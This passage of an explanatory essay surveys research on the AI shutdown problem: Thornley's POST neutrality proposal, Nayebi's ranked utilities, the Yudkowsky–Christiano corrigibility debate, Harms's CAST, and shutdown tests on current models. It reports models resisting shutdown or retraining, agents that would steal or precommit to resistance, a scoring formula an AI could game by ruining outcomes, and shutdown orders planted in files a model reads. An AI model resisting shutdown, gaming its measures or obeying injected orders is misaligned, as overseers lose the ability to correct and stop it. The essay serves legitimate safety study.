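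Training an agent to dislike tampering with the button would violate the last assumption in the list. Thornley doubts anyone could be confident that this dislike was strong and general enough.

Thorstad argues that the theorems leave out what an agent learns when someone asks it to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when asked. An AI that receives an urgent request to shut down should likewise conclude that continuing may lead to disaster, and may then prefer to stop. If it also respects people's wishes, it will care whether it tampers with the button after a request, so the last assumption fails.

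This works only for an agent that cares about disasters or about people's wishes. A paperclip maximiser that is asked to shut down learns that people foresee something bad for themselves, but this gives it no reason to stop. Thorstad answers that anyone who uses the theorems to predict a catastrophe has to show that future agents will care so little about either. That is a fair demand, but designers still need a method for when they have failed to instil the right values, which is what Thornley's own proposal is meant for.

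### Preferences only between histories of the same length

Thornley's earlier post *The Shutdown Problem* describes the task as finding preferences that training can produce and that keep an agent both useful and easy to shut down. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) develops the proposal of dropping the requirement that the agent's preferences be complete.

A history is everything the agent does and encounters up to its shutdown. Under POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories), the agent has preferences between many histories of the same length, but none between histories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random.

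This differs from indifference. Suppose a short history and a long one each bring 3 coins. An indifferent agent always chooses the long one if it brings 4 instead. A POST agent still chooses at random, even if the long history brings 4,000, although it always prefers a long history with 4 coins to a long history with 3. No single utility scale can represent these preferences, because the short history would need the same score as both long ones, which need different scores. People can have similar preferences. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, with or without chocolate chips in the mint, yet always prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

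Thornley argues that a competent POST agent won't choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown, because it is never certain how long it will run. Resistance may fail, and people may decide not to shut the agent down after all, so both actions leave some chance of every run length. Thornley then assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give up anything to change their odds, just as a customer who likes every flavour on a prize wheel equally won't pay the ice-cream seller a dollar to bias the spin. It follows that a POST agent never gives up anything to make one run length more likely than another, a property Thornley calls neutrality.

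In Thornley's main example, an agent that wants paperclips can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An expected utility maximiser resists shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because it compares the actions at each length separately and finds that allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip at both lengths.

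With some further assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger rule called Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its utility at each possible trajectory length and ignores how likely each length is. Such an agent would still give up $1 now to earn $3 in the next step. Taking the $1 gives it $1 whether shutdown comes early or late, for a sum of 2, while investing gives it 0 if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late, for a sum of 3. The agent behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it is shut down, but it doesn't need to believe anything false.

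### Training for neutrality

The training method is DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays a series of rounds in what looks to it like the same environment, and for collecting a coin worth c it receives

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the round, k is the number of available lengths, a is how often the agent has already chosen its current length, m is the most it could collect at that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in the first two rounds. In the third round, choosing the short length again multiplies its reward by 0.9, while choosing the long one multiplies it by 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible.

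Thornley and four colleagues proved that this holds for every policy that maximises the DReST reward, and first tested the method on simple agents in one gridworld. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others with different designs. Each gridworld contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown. The researchers also trained a language model on written descriptions of such worlds, each with five plans to choose from.

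Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

| Agent trained with DReST | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with the PPO algorithm | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Network trained with the A2C algorithm | 0.75 | 0.77 |
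| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The two networks scored 11% and 18% higher on usefulness than networks trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept these two networks from fitting the training worlds too closely.

These are good results for POST itself, in small worlds where the agent can work out how long each choice will let it run. They don't test the further claim that such an agent, when uncertain how long it will run, will refuse to give anything up to survive. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which Thornley co-wrote, tests shutdown more directly by inserting shutdown requests into recorded runs of AI agents.

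### What neutral agents give up

Thorstad objects that POST agents give up too much. If a short history brings 2 coins and a long one brings 100, an ordinary agent always presses the delay button and collects 100. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 51, yet both receive the maximum usefulness score. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that people are better off keeping the money whether or not they are jailed, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

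Thornley had already discussed a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect a parked car for $10. Refusing is a mistake because the owner would rather pay and keep the windshield intact than not pay and have it smashed. A POST agent has no such preference for a longer history, so it isn't making that mistake. This answers the objection that the agent reasons badly, but the agent still collects fewer coins.

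Thornley's own example shows a more serious drawback. An agent that wants to enlarge its user's bank balance can work for $1 or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and a 1% chance if it steals, so the expected value of working is about $100 and that of stealing about $3. The neutral agent steals, because stealing brings $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down. Thornley replies that the agent will then let people shut it down and retrain it to avoid crime, so only POST has to be right at the first attempt. That is an advantage if people notice the harm in time and can undo it.

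Hudson objects that the agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. Suppose the agent has a one in a thousand chance of continuing to run after a command. It can use its last step to make its machinery safe, which is worth 1 if the agent shuts down, or to prepare for more work, which is worth 3 if it keeps running. Preparing has an expected value of 0.003, against 0.999 for making the machinery safe, but under Neutrality+ the agent compares 3 with 1 and prepares. Thornley's paper contains a partial answer. Designers can make a dollar count for less in long histories, so that the agent acts as if those histories were less likely. But training fixes these weights in advance, so they would not fall when a shutdown command arrived.

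Neutrality also prevents resistance only when resisting leaves the agent worse off at one length and no better off at any other. An agent might take a successful escape as evidence of its power. If it expects 10 paperclips after resisting and surviving, instead of the 2 in the table, resisting scores 0 + 10 and allowing scores 1 + 3, so under Neutrality+ it resists. Thornley expects it to put very little effort into resisting, since effort means fewer paperclips and the agent doesn't care how likely it is to succeed. In Thornley's version of the case, the low-effort attempt raises its chance of surviving only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

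The agent can still manage the news. In Thornley's variant of the coin toss, one result would let the agent earn another $3, but people will probably shut it down before it can. If the agent built a robot to resist shutdown only after that result, its average earnings would rise from $2.50 to $3.33 in long histories and stay at $2 in short ones. The agent builds the robot if it is free, but not if it costs $1. By the same calculation, it would pay up to about 40 cents. Thornley hopes that such precommitments will usually be too expensive, and that the agent will make the affordable ones openly because hiding them would add to the expense.

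A neutral agent might still create other agents that resist shutdown. If it copies itself, the copies will be neutral too, and Thornley thinks making capable helpers of any other kind would be hard. One critic replied that a plain money-maximising program might be easier to write than a neutral one. Thornley concedes that it is hard to make agents always prefer helpers that accept shutdown.

### Ranked utilities

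*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for utilities in which no amount of a lesser good makes up for the loss of a greater one, a second departure from the standard axioms. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* approximates such a ranking by giving goods very unequal weights.

Nayebi's impossibility result concerns environments where the agent earns 0 forever after switching itself off. The agent can also tamper with its reward, replacing all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine one, and the reward function mistakenly scores some disasters above 0. No single reward function meets all five of the 2015 desiderata across all such environments, because a maximiser stays on whenever it expects to earn more than 0, and tampers when it can. The result applies only when the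 reward after shutdown is fixed at 0, whereas in the 2015 paper the designers could choose it.

Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five utilities, in this order: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects (a version of Turner's attainable utility preservation), and doing its task. The weights could be 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1, with the task utility ranging from −10 to 10. Acting without approval changes the first utility from +1 to −1, a weighted loss of 146. The agent could gain at most 145 elsewhere (84 from truthfulness, 41 from low impact and 20 from the task), so it does better by waiting.

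Nayebi proves that in a one-round version of the Off-Switch Game, the best policy for such an agent meets every desideratum except the one about successors, which doesn't arise there. The agent asks for approval before every action, which would be slow. To guarantee that people also benefit, Nayebi assumes that they switch the agent off whenever they expect its action to do more harm than stopping, and that stopping isn't harmful on average. The designers must also be able to measure honesty and impact accurately. Nayebi reports that current measures work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), and that agents working for hours will need richer data.

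In the multi-round setting, Nayebi satisfies desideratum 4 by stipulating that every new agent inherits the five utilities. If an attacker overwrites those utilities, no general procedure can determine whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

The many-round theorem also limits how patient the agent can be. Each safety margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor per step and M is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible task reward. The margin for low impact is smaller than the weight on low impact, while M is more than four times that weight, because the other three safety weights are all larger. The condition can therefore hold only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/8, so γ must be below 1/9. Larger weights don't help, because they also raise M. The guarantee covers only agents that value the next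 step's reward at less than a ninth of the present one, and Thornley's third theorem implies that agents this impatient already have little reason to give up reward in order to survive.

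## Yudkowsky and Christiano on whether an AI can learn to accept correction

Turner's and Thornley's theorems are about an agent's preferences, but developers can't write preferences directly into a modern AI system. They train a neural network on examples and hope it acquires the right preferences. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagree about whether such training can produce an AI that accepts correction and keeps accepting it as it becomes more intelligent.

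### The hard problem of corrigibility

People who build an AI know they may have made mistakes, and they want it to check with them before it does anything drastic. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, which Christiano took to be Yudkowsky's work, describes the task of building an agent that sees itself the same way. If such an agent calculated that an action had enormous utility, it would suspect an error and show the calculation to its programmers. It would also allow that it might be wrong about how they would correct it.

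Ordinary uncertainty about goals doesn't have this effect, because of the problem of fully updated deference. At the extreme, an agent might take its programmers apart molecule by molecule to learn its proper goal. A solution to the hard problem would make the agent doubt its own rule for learning from people, and averaging over the possibilities wouldn't resolve that doubt.

This attitude may have a simple core. Human values are complicated and peculiar to humans, but aliens building an AI would want much the same deference from it. Designers might teach an AI this core by having it imagine that it is prone to errors and is building another AI, then asking how it would want that AI to behave. But Arbital advises against relying on a learned version, because programmers could hardly test it enough to know that the AI would apply it in the same way once it was much more intelligent. The learned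 version might serve as a backup to specific measures such as a shutdown button.

### Christiano's broad basin

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, agreed that corrigible behaviour is simple in some sense, but expected AI systems to learn it without anyone writing down a formula. He starts from an act-based agent, which serves its overseer's short-term preferences. These include preferences about the agent itself, such as that it turn off when someone presses the off button, tell the truth, and leave its goals open to change. The agent turns off because the overseer wants it to, so the designers don't have to balance one utility function against another. Omohundro had treated agents with preferences about their own utility functions as an odd exception to the rule that AIs protect their goals, but Christiano suspected that they would be the normal case.

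The agent also has to predict what its overseer wants. In the simplest version, it predicts how happy the overseer would be with each possible action. Christiano thinks that if the agent were considering an action because it would mislead the overseer, the overseer's objection would be easy to predict, since judging whether a plan misleads someone takes less skill than inventing a deceptive plan. Predictions should also improve as the agent becomes more intelligent, and long before then researchers will see how well weaker systems make them.

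Christiano argues that small errors need not be disastrous. If an agent accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values, a slight difference in values can turn the two into adversaries. An act-based agent that is slightly wrong about its overseer's preferences still knows that the overseer would want it to understand them better. It therefore helps correct its own errors, and it builds successors that serve the overseer's actual preferences rather than its mistaken version of them. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, because designers only have to get close enough for the agent to help correct the remaining errors.

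Christiano conceded that some small changes to a mind would still push it out of the basin, so designers would need to make those changes unlikely. The agent's predictions may also fail in situations unlike its training, and learned corrigibility does not protect against that. Christiano's preferred remedy was adversarial training, in which developers look for situations that cause failures and train the system on them.

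### Why Yudkowsky calls deference anti-natural

Christiano hoped to build powerful AI by combining many weaker, well-behaved agents into a more capable system and repeating the process. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) objected that there seemed to be no concrete version of the plan in which every part worked at once.

In a comment that year, Yudkowsky granted that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than human values, but thought that training on examples labelled by people was very unlikely to find it. He called deference "anti-natural" because he thought almost any detailed way of thinking leads an agent to stop deferring if the agent follows it far enough. For example, natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, yet humans ended up with other desires and don't defer to natural selection. He also argued that a person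 brought up to respect a bizarre alien that eats babies would stop obeying it, however strong that respect, once they were intelligent and reflective enough to see that their own values don't support obeying it.

Yudkowsky made the point again in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 23, he called corrigibility "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", since an agent sent to fetch coffee can't do so if it is dead. In the next item, he compared training an AI to defer with training a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The system may give that answer in training, but everything else it has learned implies 444, so the exception will probably fail on unfamiliar problems.

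In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published online resources to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of these, reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, explains why they expect the conflict to get worse as AI improves. Solving hard problems means finding strategies that nobody anticipated and getting around obstacles, and the programmers' safeguards are also obstacles to an AI with a goal.

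*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* describes workshops MIRI ran on the problem with various mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist. Nobody came up with a really good idea. Yudkowsky and Soares don't take this as proof that no good idea exists, since far more work has gone into string theory than into this problem. But if there were a natural design for an AI that lets people fix its mistakes, they would have hoped to find a simple version of it in toy models.

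They also partly regret presenting the problem as a choice between carrying on and shutting down. They meant a button press to stand for one more yes-or-no answer from people that the AI should take into its preferences, and they now think "preference-learning problem" would have been a better name. An AI that learns preferences might remove the machinery that changes its preferences, or manipulate people into expressing ones that are easy to satisfy. Fully updated deference is another way such learning can fail.

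Several commenters on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* thought that MIRI was concluding too much from its failures. The 2015 paper covers only expected utility maximisers, and the axioms behind that model describe people, companies and language models badly. A defender replied that expected utility theory is still the best available theory of rational agents, and that nobody discards Newton's theory of gravity because it has gaps. But physicists know where Newton's theory breaks down, and nobody has comparable rules for where utility theory does. The workshops are good evidence that utility maximisers are hard to make corrigible, but much weaker evidence about the systems that training produces.

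### Agents that care about more than the future

Yudkowsky's argument is about consequentialists, agents that choose actions by the future states they lead to. Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, objected that a capable AI could also care about things other than future states. Yudkowsky had argued that inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, a diner who pays a cent to swap pineapple pizza for mushroom, and another cent to swap back, has lost two cents and gained nothing. Byrnes replied that this is a waste only if the diner cares which pizza they end up with, because a diner who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth gets entertainment for the two cents.

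Byrnes sketched an AI that rates every plan on how well it fits each of two descriptions, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". The second description covers the whole course of the plan as well as the final state. A plan to take power from people and give it back later would fit it poorly, because people would not have remained in control throughout. Plans to disable the off switch, or to build a successor without one, would also get a poor rating for control, so the AI would avoid them.

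One reader pointed out that the utility functions in MIRI's 2015 paper score the whole sequence of first action, observation and second action, not just future states. Byrnes accepted this, but still thought that Yudkowsky, in his informal arguments, assumed an AI concerned only with the long-term future.

Another reader asked how the AI would combine the two ratings. If it multiplies them, a plan rated 50 for paperclips and 1 for control scores 50, while one rated 100 for paperclips and 0.9 for control scores 90. The AI would choose the second plan, giving up some human control to make more paperclips. The stronger the AI's search, the more such plans it will find. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* raises a similar worry about the "nearest unblocked strategy", a harmful plan that an AI's other preferences happen not to rule out.

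A third reader noticed that an AI that simply preferred the outcome "people press the button and the AI turns off" would have a reason to make people press it. People want an AI that would turn off if they chose to press the button, and that condition is about cause and effect.

Byrnes replied to the request for detail that the sketch was meant only to answer the claim that this line of research is doomed, not to be a finished plan. It does answer that claim, because humans have both kinds of preference and still invented rocket engines. But nobody has shown that the preference for human control would persist in an AI that searches much harder than people do. Byrnes later became somewhat more sceptical of the approach.

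### Where the two still differ

MIRI and Christiano mean different things by "corrigible". MIRI's narrow sense centres on an AI that lets people switch it off or change its goals, even when its goals are wrong. Christiano's broad sense also covers helping people to stay informed, clarify their preferences and keep control of their resources. *Simplifying Corrigibility* offers a compromise: most of the broad list isn't anti-natural. On this view, an AI that wants roughly what people want and doesn't resist modification will try to give itself the other properties, so only the lack of resistance needs a special solution.

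They also picture different agents. Yudkowsky has in mind an AI powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and he expects that stopping them would require long-range planning towards an outcome. Christiano's agent chooses each action because its overseer would approve of it.

Christiano expects machine learning with enough computing power to reproduce corrigible reasoning closely. Yudkowsky expects the trained network to match that reasoning on the training examples but depart from it in other cases, because many ways of thinking would fit the same examples. Christiano's point that an overseer's objections are easy to predict doesn't settle this, because an AI can know that its overseer would object to a plan without caring.

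Finally, they disagree about what happens as the AI becomes more intelligent. Christiano expects it to become more corrigible because it will predict its overseer better, while Yudkowsky expects it to find more reasons not to defer. In one online discussion, a sceptic doubted that the basin would keep an AI's goals stable as it learned and reflected. A defender answered that any goal can drift. For example, an AI trained to make money might decide that it would earn more if it enjoyed its work, change itself to enjoy it, and end up working for no pay. The sceptic agreed, but replied that the basin was supposed to solve this problem. The sceptic seems right, because an AI in the basin corrects what it recognises as errors, and this doesn't help if reflection changes what it counts as an error.

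### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, combined parts of both views in independent work. In *CAST* (Corrigibility As Singular Target), Harms (2024) argued that developers should train AI to be corrigible and give it no other basic goal. Like Yudkowsky, Harms thinks that obedience, caution, openness and willingness to be shut down may all come from one simple property. Like Christiano, Harms expects an almost corrigible AI to help its makers improve it. But Harms doesn't expect the property to emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences, and so thinks developers have to aim for it directly.

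The case for making corrigibility an AI's only goal rests on instrumental convergence, because any second goal, such as good outcomes for the world, would give the AI a reason to resist correction. Corrigibility is almost the only useful goal that an AI wouldn't try to protect from change. An AI with only this goal could still do other work, because its makers would ask it to. Harms didn't know whether the basin of attraction around corrigibility would be strong enough to overcome the anti-natural pressure away from it, and warned that a corrigible AI would also serve anyone who misused it.

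In November 2025 Harms published an account of the proposal's flaws. The worst was in a formula meant to measure how much power the AI leaves its user. The formula takes an imagined instruction that expresses one randomly drawn set of values and rates the outcome by those values. It then subtracts the rating the outcome would get, by the same values, if the instruction expressed another random set. In the subtracted case the instruction always matches what the imagined user really wants, while in the first case it often doesn't. An AI that can tell when the instruction matches the user's wishes can raise its score by ruining the outcome whenever it does.

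For example, suppose users are equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and ruin −10.

| AI's behaviour | First average | Subtracted average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serves the drink requested | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Serves the request if it doesn't match the user's real wish, and ruins everything if it does | −4.5 | −10 | 5.5 |

Real users mostly ask for what they want, so the second AI would usually cause a disaster. As with utility indifference in 2015, the problem came from a minus sign in front of something the designers valued.

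Harms also came to think that the image of a basin obscures how hard the last improvement might be. An AI may behave almost corrigibly and yet have a mind very unlike that of a fully corrigible AI, so the last improvement might require a different architecture rather than a small adjustment. Developers may also run out of visible faults to fix long before the AI is safe. A mechanic who stops an engine's grinding noise can run the engine to check whether the fault is still there, but running a very powerful AI to check could cause an irreversible disaster. Harms still considers corrigibility the best target, but thinks people shouldn't build such an AI until they understand minds much better.

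### Shutdown tests on current models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked thirteen AI models to solve maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

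Clearer instructions greatly reduced the models' resistance to shutdown. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow shutdown even if it interfered with its task, and in 2% when told that this instruction took priority over all others. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining that the way to allow shutdown was to keep fetching problems. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* quotes an account in which resistance also fell to zero when the researchers told each model that it would be deleted and replaced with a better one.

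The DeepMind researchers concluded that the models were mostly confused about what people wanted. A Palisade researcher replied that confusion doesn't explain why some models resisted after explicit instructions about priority, or why resistance rose when the instruction came from the developer instead of the user.

*ShutdownMod* (October 2026) covers more situations. In its 63,000 tests, seven models were partway through recorded software work when they received one of six shutdown requests, such as a plain order to stop or a warning that the budget had nearly run out. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to verify that the request came from its operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance. The table gives the rates for two sets of benchmark tasks and for smaller runs in which the models could not verify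 the request.

| Model | SWE-bench, verifiable | SWE-bench, not verifiable | Terminal-Bench, verifiable | Terminal-Bench, not verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
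| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% |

Some of this resistance is reasonable caution, because a model that stops readily for its operator may also stop for an impostor if it can't check who sent the request. When the researchers hid an unauthorised shutdown request in files that the models read during a task, Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok in 15, Fable in one and Qwen in none.

Yudkowsky's side can point out that these models resisted shutdown during ordinary tasks, although nobody had given them survival as a goal. In one test, Kimi was ordered to stop because its budget was running out, and it treated the order as a reason to finish faster. But resistance doesn't simply rise with capability. The three models that resisted in Schlatter's study were the most capable ones it tested, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 had resistance rates at or below 0.3% in every setting with verification.

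A critic of MIRI complained that its supporters count each case of resistance as confirmation but dismiss compliance by saying current models are too weak to matter. The 2025 resources present Claude 3 Opus's resistance to retraining in 2024 as something MIRI had long expected, yet a later study found that models of similar capability often don't resist. A defender replied that models may recognise a test and behave accordingly. That is a real problem, but *ShutdownMod* reduces it by also using 50 recorded sessions with real developers, which AI judges found about as hard to distinguish from ordinary use as genuine transcripts. Yudkowsky's prediction is about much more intelligent systems, so low rates of resistance today don't refute it, and high rates in o3 or Grok 4 do little to confirm it.

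Christiano's side can claim that ordinary training already produces models that usually stop when a verified operator tells them to. But mispredicting what the operator wants doesn't explain all of the remaining failures. In the developer sessions, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. In about a fifth of the non-compliant responses in those sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose to postpone, so some of these cases are less serious than they sound.

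Neither experiment tests the basin itself, because the researchers recorded only whether a model stopped, not whether it would help its developers make it more corrigible or build successors that accept correction. *ShutdownMod* would also give a perfect score to a model that talked its operator out of sending the request, and it covers only goals given in the models' instructions, not goals acquired in training. In the discussion of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, Harms thought that people would have to test whether almost corrigible systems move into the basin or out of it, and then hope that a good result held for superintelligence.
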